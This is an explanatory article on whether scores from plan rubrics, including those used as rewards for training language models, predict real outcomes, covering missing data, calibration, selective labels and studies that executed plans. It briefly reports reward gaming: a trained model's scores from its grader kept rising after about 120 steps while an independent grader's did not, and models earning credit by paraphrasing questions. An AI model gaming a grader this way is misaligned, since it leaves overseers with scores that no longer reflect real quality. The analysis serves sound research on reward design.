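# Validating plan rubrics against the outcomes that resolve

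## What a plan rubric is and why outcomes are often missing

A plan rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. Funders, ethics committees and managers use such lists because they have to decide before there are results. More recently, developers of large language models have used rubrics for training. A model writes an answer or a plan, a second model scores it against the rubric, and training makes the first model more likely to produce responses that score higher. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2026) applied this method to medicine and science, where judging an answer takes more than checking whether it is right or wrong.

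A rubric is useful if the plans that score well also tend to go well. Checking this requires plans with known results, but the results of many plans never become known.

### Scores, outcomes and the audit date

A plan, for present purposes, is any written proposal of steps towards a stated goal, such as a research proposal or the protocol of a clinical trial. Each criterion on the list is a rubric item. A grader (a person or a model) gives the plan a mark s on each item, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the rubric weights w say how much each item counts. The rubric score S is the weighted total over all K items:

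S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for rubric rewards in general. If the weights sum to 1 and no mark exceeds 1, S ranges from 0 to 1.

Y is the outcome of carrying out the plan. In the simplest case, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The audit date is the day someone compares scores with the outcomes known so far. R is 1 if a plan's outcome has resolved by that date and 0 if it hasn't, so a plan with R = 0 in March may well have R = 1 in September.

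Forecasting research already records outcomes this way. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasters on 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark that had resolved by the audit date, September 16, 2026. Questions still open on that date had R = 0 and did not count toward the result.

### A concrete case: rubrics for research plans

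In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans. They needed thousands of rubrics and had no experts to write them, so they used language models to extract them from published papers. One model read a paper, described its research problem as a goal, and drafted 15 items that any valid plan for that goal should satisfy. Another model cut the list to ten. One goal is to build a system that automatically rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools. Its rubric requires full automation, as the goal does, but also a rule for when to stop rewriting, which the goal never mentions.

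On top of the ten goal-specific items sit seven general guidelines, the same for every goal. The relevant part of the plan should:

- handle everything the item asks for
- be detailed and specific
- have no overlooked flaws
- have a well-justified rationale
- be efficient in cost and effort
- raise no ethical issues
- be consistent with the rest of the plan

For each of the ten items, the grader finds the part of the plan that addresses it and lists every guideline that part violates. An item passes only if the list is empty, so a plan that addresses an item vaguely gets no credit for it. The score is the fraction of items passed, and the training reward is this score minus a penalty of 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or ignores the required format. The grader is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It receives the rubric, while the plan-writing model receives only the goal.

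Every item here has the same weight, one tenth. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead kept Goel and colleagues' general guidelines as a separate set of criteria worth 0.3 of the total, and gave 0.07 to each of ten criteria specific to the question. Neither team fitted its weights to the outcomes of executed plans. Wang and colleagues also found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone, so a model can earn part of the score by paraphrasing the question.

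S also depends heavily on who does the grading. Goel and colleagues had three leading models grade the trained model's plans for machine-learning goals, using the same plans and rubrics for each. GPT-5-Thinking passed 23.2% of the items, Claude-4-Sonnet 30.2% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 40.9%. The training grader also became less reliable during training. After roughly 120 steps, its scores kept rising, but those from Claude-4-Sonnet, which had no part in the training, no longer rose with them. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Comparing S with Y later requires a record of which grader produced S.

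### What the experts checked

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans for 100 research goals. Each goal had one plan from the model before training and one from the model after it. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison, or 225 hours in total. According to the abstract, the experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals, but in the results section the same 70% (±5.3 points) is a share of individual annotations. The average usefulness rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items at least "necessary" for a good plan. In the conference version, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2026), they preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model,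 for 59.6% of goals.

These are all judgements of plans, and nobody carried out any of the 200 plans to see what resulted. When experts judged which plan would lead to better research results if followed exactly, they chose the trained model's plan 73.4% of the time. Those answers are forecasts made from reading two documents, not measured outcomes. The 84% is also a measure of opinion, since it reflects whether experts think a good plan needs the item. They may be right, but a plan that passes the item may be no more likely to succeed than one that fails it.

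The experts preferred the trained model's plans less than half the time on some criteria: 36.4% for feasibility and 43.7% for clarity of execution. This matters because people are presumably less likely to try a plan that looks needlessly complicated, and a plan that nobody tries never has an outcome.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would be to implement each plan and observe the results, but they write that experiments are slow and expensive and that most open-ended scientific questions have no simulator. Machine-learning research can run entirely on computers, but current AI agents still struggle to carry it out. In medicine, learning by trial and error from flawed early plans would waste resources and raise ethical problems. Goel and colleagues argue that researchers can often spot a plan's flaws before anyone starts on it, that a training signal only needs to be roughly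 right, and that expert preference is a useful proxy when the model's job is to assist human scientists. These are reasonable arguments for training on rubrics, but they don't establish how well S predicts Y.

### The hybrid reward

Some plans do get carried out, and it would be odd to throw their results away. A hybrid reward uses the outcome where it has resolved and the rubric score where it has not:

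reward = R × Y + (1 − R) × S

Suppose a rubric has scored three research plans. By the audit date, plan A, which scored 0.8, has finished its experiment and succeeded. Plan B also scored 0.8, but its experiment is still running. Plan C scored 0.6 and failed. A and C get rewards of 1 and 0 based on their outcomes. B has no outcome yet, so its reward is its rubric score of 0.8.

Other published rewards mix the two signals on every case instead of switching between them. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, blends a rubric score with a reward for the correct final answer in fixed proportions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a rule-based check of the answer with a learned reward model's score. Both need an answer that can be checked during training, which plans seldom have.

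Chai and colleagues left outcomes out altogether and trained their forecasters only on a rubric for the quality of research and reasoning. They argued that real events take weeks or months to resolve, and that once an event has resolved, a lucky guess looks just like a sound forecast. As evidence, they examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors got the outcome right about as often as attempts without them. They concluded that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but the finding could also mean that the errors they looked for make little difference to whether a forecast is right.

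### Four reasons an outcome is missing

Clinical trials are among the best-documented plans, and they give a rough idea of how often outcomes are missing. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) followed up 347 trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. They searched for results about eight and a half years after approval, and wrote to or phoned investigators when the record was unclear.

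The most obvious reason for a missing outcome is that nobody adopted the plan. Speich and colleagues left out trials that never recruited a participant, so their sample contains only plans that somebody acted on. Most AI-generated plans must go unadopted, since a model can write a thousand in an afternoon. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases get an outcome.

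Other outcomes are not yet due. Speich and colleagues also excluded trials that were still running at follow-up, after more than eight years. These outcomes will eventually be known, but on any audit date quick plans will be overrepresented among those that have resolved, and they may end differently from slow ones.

Other plans are carried out but leave no usable result, because nobody measured it, nobody published it or nobody can trace it back to the plan. Of the 347 trials, 71 (20.5%) had no results available in any journal or registry. For AI-generated plans, tracing results is likely to be the bigger problem. Goel and colleagues expect scientists to refine the model's plan before implementing it, and if a scientist keeps half the plan and replaces the rest, it is hard to say whether the result is due to the model's plan or the scientist's changes.

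Finally, people abandon plans, or finish them and get an ambiguous answer. Investigators discontinued 108 of the 347 trials (31.1%), most often because they could not recruit enough patients. Whether a discontinued trial has an outcome depends on the definition of Y. If Y is whether the plan itself worked, failing to recruit is a clear 0, but if Y is whether the treatment works, Y is missing because the trial ended without an answer. Auditors need to define Y before they see the scores, because choosing the definition afterward can change the result quite a lot.

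These reasons overlap. In Speich and colleagues' data, 34 of the 71 trials without results had been discontinued. All 12 trials that stopped for futility, because the treatment looked unlikely to show a benefit, had results available, but seven of the 13 that stopped for organisational or strategic reasons had none.

### Rubin's three classes of missing data

The harm from missing outcomes depends less on how many are missing than on why they are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and the standard classification comes from that work. As the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains, every data point has some probability of being missing, and the classes differ in what that probability depends on.

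Outcomes are missing completely at random if every plan's outcome is equally likely to be missing. For example, a disk failure might wipe the result files of a random tenth of a laboratory's projects, regardless of their quality. This makes the sample smaller without biasing it.

Outcomes are missing at random if the probability that one is missing depends only on recorded information, and not on the outcome itself once that information is known. Despite the name, the gaps can be systematic. In the trial data, results were available for 91.7% of industry-sponsored trials and 66.3% of the others. Sponsorship is recorded, so if successes and failures were equally likely to go unreported within each sponsorship group, the results would be missing at random, and an analyst could correct for the gaps by comparing trials only within each group. Speich and colleagues do not show that this condition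 holds.

The rubric score can be one of the recorded variables related to whether outcomes are available. The same study measured how fully each protocol reported the items of SPIRIT, a reporting guideline for trial protocols that is in effect a plan rubric for completeness. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with lower odds that the results were unavailable, with an adjusted odds ratio (the odds in one group divided by the odds in another) of 0.71. So R rose with something very like S, and the plans available for checking a rubric of that kind would disproportionately be those that score high on it.

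Outcomes are missing not at random if the probability that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, one research group tries a plan, sees it fail and moves on without reporting it, while another group's plan works and the group writes it up. The two plans may have had the same score, field and sponsor, in which case nothing on record explains why one result is missing.

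An auditor cannot tell from the resolved data alone which of these last two situations they are in. That would require comparing the outcomes of resolved and unresolved plans that look alike on paper, and the outcomes of the unresolved plans are missing.

The central difficulty in validating a plan rubric is that we can check it only on plans whose outcomes resolved (R = 1), but we rely on it for plans whose outcomes are missing (R = 0). Suppose 200 plans all scored 0.8, and 120 of them have resolved, with 84 successes, a rate of 70%. If the other 80 outcomes are missing at random given the score, those plans will also succeed about 70% of the time. If failures tend to go unreported, the success rate of those 80 might be 40%, and the data from the 120 resolved plans would look the same. Within this group, a hybrid reward uses the rubric score only for the 80 unresolved plans.

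## What it means for a rubric score to predict outcomes, and what direct tests found

A rubric can predict outcomes in several senses. Successful plans may tend to score higher than failed ones, or a score of 0.8 may mean an 80% chance of success. The score may also improve on what people could guess without reading the plan, or identify the better of two plans for the same goal. A rubric can have one of these properties without the others, but most studies report a single correlation between scores and outcomes, which mixes them together.

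### Discrimination, calibration and gain over a baseline

Discrimination is a rubric's ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect rubric gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

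A rubric is calibrated if about 80% of the plans that score 0.8 succeed, about 30% of those that score 0.3 succeed, and so on. The share of items a plan passes need not match its chance of success, since a plan that passes eight items out of ten may have a 20% chance of working. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank plans. It does matter in a hybrid reward, which puts rubric scores and outcomes on the same scale and so counts a score of 0.8 as four-fifths of a success.

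The gain over a baseline is the improvement on a forecast that ignores the plan's content. The simplest baseline gives every plan the overall success rate, and a stronger one might use the field or the size of the budget. The rubric and the baseline can be compared by Brier score, the average of (S − Y)², where S is the forecast probability of success and Y is 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. If 70% of plans succeed, a forecast of 0.7 for every plan has a Brier score of 0.21, so a rubric with a Brier score of 0.20 is barely better than the simplest baseline.

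A benchmark from spatial biology, the study of where different genes are active in a tissue, shows how much these properties can differ. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data and 24 scientific questions, and a program checked each final answer against a fixed key. Four language models also graded the full record of 792 runs against a rubric for each question. These rubrics scored completed work, so the graders had far more information than anyone grading a plan would have.

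Only 47 of the 792 runs (5.9%) passed. Passing runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric and failing runs 45.8%. The AUC was a respectable 0.79, but the correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.24, mostly because so few runs passed. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve of the same width and half the runs had passed, an AUC of 0.79 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5. The same rubric can therefore look weak or fairly strong depending on the success rate and on which statistic a study reports.

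Treated as probabilities, the rubric scores would have a Brier score of at least 0.20, much worse than the 0.056 from forecasting the overall pass rate of 5.9% for every run. Rescaling the scores would fix much of this problem, but not all of it. In the top tenth of rubric scores, 34.2% of runs passed, nearly six times the overall rate, but the pass rate did not rise steadily across the middle tenths. Diks and colleagues conclude that very high scores are informative but small or moderate differences in score are not.

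Runs averaged about 0.47 on the rubric but 0.06 on the actual outcome. If unresolved runs were similar to resolved ones, a run would receive about eight times as much from a hybrid reward built on such scores by staying unresolved, and training would favour plans whose outcomes never arrive. The AUC of 0.79 doesn't reflect this gap, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank runs.

The four graders agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.93 between pairs, but this is not evidence that they were right. Among runs on the same question with the same result, agents' average scores ranged from 26.8 points below expectation to 11.6 above. The highest-scoring agents ran OpenAI and Anthropic models, and all four graders were also models from those companies. Diks and colleagues suspect that the graders were partly responding to style.

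### Ranking rival plans for the same goal

People often use a rubric to choose among several plans for one goal. A rubric's ability to separate successful plans from failed ones across different goals is a poor guide to how well it will help them choose, because some goals are easier than others. A rubric that gives high scores to all plans for easy goals and low scores to all plans for hard ones will correlate with success but won't help anyone choose a plan.

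*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses. It was 0.27 within prompts, calculated by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels.

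To see what this means for a choice, Landesberg calculated the share of the possible gain that the judge delivered:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best picks − average quality of random picks)

Picking the judge's favourite response recovered 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given. The judge's favourite was the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% expected from a random pick.

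Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation of 0.47 is the sum of a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part. With Landesberg's figures, the within-prompt part is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, so nearly all of the overall correlation reflects agreement about which prompts get good responses.

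Ties made things worse, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and two-thirds of comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie. When Landesberg instead asked the same model which of two responses was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. This test used pairs rather than sets of four, and it included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both methods' results. Plan rubrics are even more prone to ties, because a rubric with ten equally weighted pass/fail items, like the research-plan rubric of Goel and colleagues, has only eleven possible scores.

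Landesberg's study used quality ratings of chat responses, so it didn't test plans or the results of acting on them. The gap between the overall correlation and the correlation within prompts may be quite different for plans. Diks and colleagues found almost no gap in their spatial-biology data, where rubric scores correlated with success at 0.36 overall and 0.34 within questions. Their measure of success pools an agent's repeated attempts at a question, apparently with partial credit. An audit of a plan rubric has to calculate the correlation within goals, because it can't be inferred from the overall correlation.

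A rubric used for training must also distinguish between plans for the same goal. When a model writes several plans for one goal and learns from the differences in their rewards, a bonus that every plan receives doesn't help it learn which plan is better.

### How luck limits measured validity

Even an ideal rubric cannot correlate perfectly with outcomes, because the plan doesn't determine everything that happens afterwards. Suppose many teams carried out the same plan independently. The average of their results would be the plan's expected outcome, T. The single observed outcome, Y, is T plus luck. The reliability of the outcome is the share of its variance that comes from differences between plans in T, or Var(T)/Var(Y).

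If luck is unrelated to the rubric score, it adds nothing to the covariance between score and outcome, but it does widen the spread of outcomes. A correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads, so luck shrinks it by a fixed factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the correlation between S and T. If it is 0.6 and the reliability is 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.30.

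A reliability of 0.25 is not extreme for outcomes that are either success or failure. Suppose half of all plans have a 75% chance of success and the other half have a 25% chance, a large difference that a rubric should detect. The variance of the chances is 0.0625 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.25, so the reliability is 0.25. A rubric that put every plan in the correct half would have a correlation of only 0.5 with outcomes and an AUC of only 0.75.

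Luck in this sense includes everything the plan leaves open, such as the skill of the people who carry it out. *Merit or networks?* (2026), a study of journal placement in economics, uses separate ratings for a paper's idea and its execution, which gives a rough idea of how much execution can matter. Among papers with ideas in the top group, 35.7% of those with top-group execution appeared in one of the five leading journals, compared with 9.6% of those with bottom-group execution. Journal placement is itself a judgement about finished work, but a rubric applied only to the ideas would have missed this nearly fourfold difference.

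The formula can also be misused to explain away a weak correlation. For example, assuming a reliability of 0.04 turns an observed correlation of 0.10 into a supposed true correlation of 0.5. Estimating reliability instead of assuming it requires carrying out the same plan more than once, which is feasible for computer experiments but rarely for anything else. The correction also increases the statistical uncertainty. If reliability is 0.25, dividing by √0.25 doubles both the estimate and its margin of error.

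The assumption that luck is unrelated to the score can fail too. If high-scoring plans attract better teams or larger budgets, they will succeed more often for reasons unrelated to their content, and the observed correlation will overstate the rubric's validity.

### The objection that good decisions can end badly

Some people would object that later outcomes are the wrong standard for a rubric, because a plan deserves credit for how well it uses the information available at the time. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 95% survival rate has made a good decision even if the patient dies, and winning the lottery doesn't make buying the ticket a good decision. Chai and colleagues make a version of this objection when they argue for training forecasters on reasoning alone and worry about lucky guesses.

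One failure is weak evidence about the quality of a plan, since even plans with a 75% chance of success fail a quarter of the time. But across many plans, good decisions have to lead to good outcomes more often than bad ones do, or it is hard to see what makes them good. A rubric can therefore be validated on many plans together. If 100 plans each have a 75% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, between about 66 and 84 will succeed in 95% of cases. If a rubric gives all 100 a score of 0.75 and only 40 succeed, bad luck is not a credible explanation.

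Averaging over many plans reduces the effect of luck only if luck affects each plan independently. If a funding cut ends every project in one field in the same year, or a new AI model makes a whole class of research plans pointless, a thousand affected plans give little more information about luck than one, and averaging over them won't help. An auditor would need plans from several years and several fields.

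It also covers only the items meant to predict success. Goel and colleagues' rubric includes a general guideline that a plan should raise no ethical issues. A plan that skips the consent forms might well finish faster and succeed more often, but that would be no reason to drop the guideline. Auditors should therefore separate items that predict the outcome from items that limit how anyone may pursue it, and test only the predictive items against Y.

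### Validity among all, resolved and unresolved plans

Each of these properties also depends on which plans the auditor considers. In the earlier example of 200 plans that all scored 0.8, the success rate was 70% among the 120 resolved plans and possibly 40% among the other 80. The rate among all 200 would then be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, so the same score would correspond to three different success rates.

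The distinction between resolved and unresolved plans also applies to discrimination and to ranking plans within a goal. A rubric might separate successes from failures well among resolved plans but badly among unresolved ones, for instance because the plans that take longest to resolve fail for reasons the rubric doesn't cover.

A funder who wants to score next year's proposals needs a rubric that is valid among all plans. A hybrid reward uses the score only for unresolved plans, so the rubric must be valid among those. An audit of existing records covers only resolved plans, so it measures neither kind of validity.

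For a plan that nobody adopted, Y is what would have happened if someone had carried it out. The only way to observe Y is to have someone carry out the plan.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a direct test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using research ideas from an earlier study in which expert reviewers had scored each idea from its written description. Researchers in natural language processing had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the others. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test each within three months.

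Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers. Each chose their preferred topics from a list of seven and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. Researchers ordinarily pick the ideas that look best, but random assignment made high-scoring and low-scoring ideas equally likely to be tested. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the core method. The 43 who finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

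The table gives the average scores on a ten-point scale before and after execution, and the correlation between the two across ideas. The 95% intervals come from the standard Fisher transformation, not from the paper. The transformation converts a correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.22 for 24 ideas and 0.25 for 19.

| | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
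|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.52 to 0.38) |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.32 (−0.64 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.27 to 0.60) |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.54) | 0.02 (−0.44 to 0.47) |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 (−0.48 to 0.32) | 0.16 (−0.32 to 0.57) |

The clearest result is in the average scores. Before execution, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas, and the AI ideas fell significantly further on every measure. They ended up below the human ideas on all four, although those final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was treated as one data point. The initial scores were miscalibrated and overrated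 the AI ideas more, so the same score meant something different depending on who had written the idea.

The correlations are much harder to interpret because their intervals are very wide. The estimates suggest that scores on paper were unrelated to scores after execution. Combining the two groups gives an overall correlation of 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. A rubric with a true correlation of 0.6 and an outcome reliability of 0.25 would show an observed correlation of 0.30, which the study can't rule out for either group. The study does make a strong relationship unlikely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a study would need about 85 finished projects, or almost 8,800 hours of work at the same number of hours per project.

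The outcome in this study is also a review score. The reviewers who scored projects after execution saw the experimental results, so their scores are much better evidence than opinions about a proposal. Effectiveness is the closest to a measured result, since it depends on whether the method beat established alternatives. Novelty and excitement are still matters of taste. Each project had only four or five reviewers, so part of the variation in the final scores must come from who reviewed which project, which makes the outcome even less reliable.

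A third of the recruits never finished. Si and colleagues report that one dropped out because the idea was too vague and the rest for personal reasons. That may be entirely true, but people may be more likely to drop out for personal reasons when their project is dull. If so, the 43 finished projects are slightly better, on average, than the full set of projects.

Si and colleagues also examined why the AI ideas' scores fell so far. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas tended to assume that the method would work and scored them accordingly. One wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. After execution, reviewers commented on missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak results, which they had rarely raised before. Some plans contained flaws that a stricter reading might have caught. One AI idea relied on a dataset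 that doesn't exist. Six others called for human evaluators, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, though excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to rubrics today. The reviewers rated ideas on a few broad scales rather than a checklist of specific items, and the ideas covered only prompting techniques. Models have also improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the drop for AI ideas may be out of date, but ratings still need to be checked against results.

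### Predicting published results

Another approach uses published results instead of running new experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed all results from the descriptions, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair address the same research goal, so this directly tests how well competing ideas can be ranked.

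Experts did badly on a set of 45 pairs. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds made a prediction for each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. The interval around that figure is about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, but not much. Off-the-shelf language models did no better than guessing on the full set of 1,585 test pairs. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 77% of the full set and 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs.

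Wen and colleagues' figures are a reason to put little weight on the experts' forecasts in *Training AI Co-Scientists*. If outcomes in this field were mostly luck, no predictor could reach 77%, so the descriptions contain information about which idea will work, but experts and untrained models fail to extract it.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found much the same with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past results predicted the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, and GPT-5 without such training did so in 61.1%. In a step that comes close to a test of rubrics, they had GPT-5 assess 2,125 pairs with structured, rubric-style reasoning before it named a winner, and kept the 1,369 (64%) it got right. That is better than chance, but only slightly better than GPT-5's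 accuracy on the test pairs. GPT-5 devised its own criteria for each pair, and its training data may have included some of the published results, so a fixed rubric applied to new plans could do worse.

Both datasets consist of published results, and a new method usually has to beat older ones to be published, so a forecaster who always picked the newer idea might do well. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas, apparently part of the same research programme as Si and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy fell to 63.6%. With so few ideas this is a rough estimate, but it is more relevant to plans that have not been selected for publication.

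An untested idea can also look better than a tested one. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each with the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. Reading only the text, the judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of those ten rewrites may have been better, since nobody tested them. But if the tested version contains compromises that the experiments made necessary, a rubric that rewards neatness will score it lower for them.

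### Systems that plan and carry out their own research

AI agents can now run many experiments, which makes it much easier to observe both a plan and its result. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI research systems a brief based on a published paper about decoding movement from brain recordings. Each system went through the whole process twice, reviewing the literature, stating its claims, planning and running the experiments, and writing up the results. Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored every stage against rubrics based on the original paper.

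Every system scored lower on execution (42.2 out of 100 on average) than on design and planning (60.9). This gap is the main finding, but it doesn't show whether planning scores predict execution scores, because the prediction would have been perfect if every system had lost exactly 18.7 points.

The correlation, calculated from the published averages for each system, is 0.87 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.97). This is by far the highest figure in any of these studies, but it is probably weak evidence about the plans themselves, because each system carried out its own plan. A stronger model would produce both a better plan and better execution even if the plan made no difference. The same problem arose with Landesberg's easy and hard prompts, but here it comes from differences between systems. Among the five systems built on the same model, GPT-5.5, the correlation drops to 0.47, and with only five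 data points the interval is −0.71 to 0.96. One of the five, DeepScientist, planned slightly better than GPT-5.5 in a plain coding tool (59 against 56) but executed about half as well (21 against 41).

Jiang and colleagues also ran three of the systems with plans taken from the original paper instead of their own. Execution scores rose by 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points. Because each system stayed the same, this is better evidence that the plan matters, but part of the gain may come from the scoring. The paper's plan includes the comparisons and thresholds that the judges look for, whereas a system with its own plan can lose marks for running a sensible experiment that the rubric doesn't list. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed to meet the main claim's criterion partly because it chose its own methods for comparison.

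The outcome measure is too unreliable to support comparing the two runs of a single system, which would otherwise be the natural way to separate the quality of the plan from the ability of the system. Claude Opus 5 gave Claude Code an execution score of 57.2 for its first run and 75.0 for its second, while GPT-6 Astra gave the same two runs 47.0 and 30.9. In GPT-5.6 Sol's second run, Claude Opus 5 awarded full marks for completion on all ten required claims, but its verdicts list only three as meeting their success criterion, which the rubric requires for full marks.

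## When outcomes exist only for adopted plans

Si and colleagues assigned ideas to researchers at random, so an idea's score had no effect on whether anyone tested it. Outside an experiment, someone chooses which plans to carry out. A funder reads 200 proposals, pays for a handful and later sees how those turned out. The rejected proposals may have been worse, or better in ways the funder missed, but they have no results to compare with their scores.

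### Selective labels

The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether they came back for the hearing, but if the judge orders detention, nobody learns what they would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) formalised this situation for machine learning, where a "label" is a known outcome, and proposed a remedy that uses differences between judges.

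*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the consequence as a difference between two probabilities. Let X be everything on record about a case, let D be 1 if the decision-maker lets the case through, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs. A model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome among cases let through, but the goal was to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance among all cases. The paper also gives an example of a kind of case that may never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such defendants, court records contain nothing about how they behave on release, and a prediction for them can only extrapolate from other defendants.

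For plans, D is 1 if somebody adopts and carries out the plan, and X includes the rubric score S. The examples below assume that every adopted plan resolves, so R = D. This assumption separates the effects of adoption from those of delay and lost results.

A developer who hopes to replace a funding panel with a rubric must test the rubric on data that the panel's decisions produced. D'Amour (2025) describes this general problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

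Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. Definitive tests such as biopsies are expensive or risky, so doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill. A study of a cheaper test therefore has confirmed diagnoses mostly for those patients and can misestimate the test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes analysed this bias in 1983, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) note in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

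### Adoption based on the score alone

Suppose a rubric passes or fails each of 200 plans, 100 of which would succeed if carried out. It passes 60 of the plans that would succeed and 30 of the 100 that would not. A funder carries out all 90 plans that passed and a random 11 of the 110 that failed. Of those 11, four succeed, which is the expected number. The auditor then has outcomes for 101 plans.

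| | All 200 plans | The 101 adopted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of plans that pass the rubric | 67% | 67% |
| Success rate of plans that fail the rubric | 36% | 36% |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of successful plans that pass | 60% | 94% |
| Share of unsuccessful plans that fail the rubric | 70% | 19% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between score and success | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The success rates are right because, among plans with the same score, adoption is unrelated to the outcome. In Rubin's terms, the outcomes are missing at random. The odds ratio is also right, since it depends only on the two success rates. Everything else in the table depends on the mix of high and low scores, which the funder has changed. The rubric seems to recognise 94% of successful plans only because nobody carried out 36 plans that failed the rubric but would have succeeded.

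If the funder had carried out only the plans that passed the rubric, the auditor would still know that 67% of them succeeded, but couldn't tell whether the plans that failed it would have done worse.

The drop in the correlation is an example of range restriction. When a funder adopts only high-scoring plans, the adopted plans differ little in score, so luck accounts for more of the remaining differences in outcome. Suppose scores and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation r of 0.50 across all plans. Let k be the standard deviation of the adopted plans' scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. Then:

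correlation among adopted plans = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

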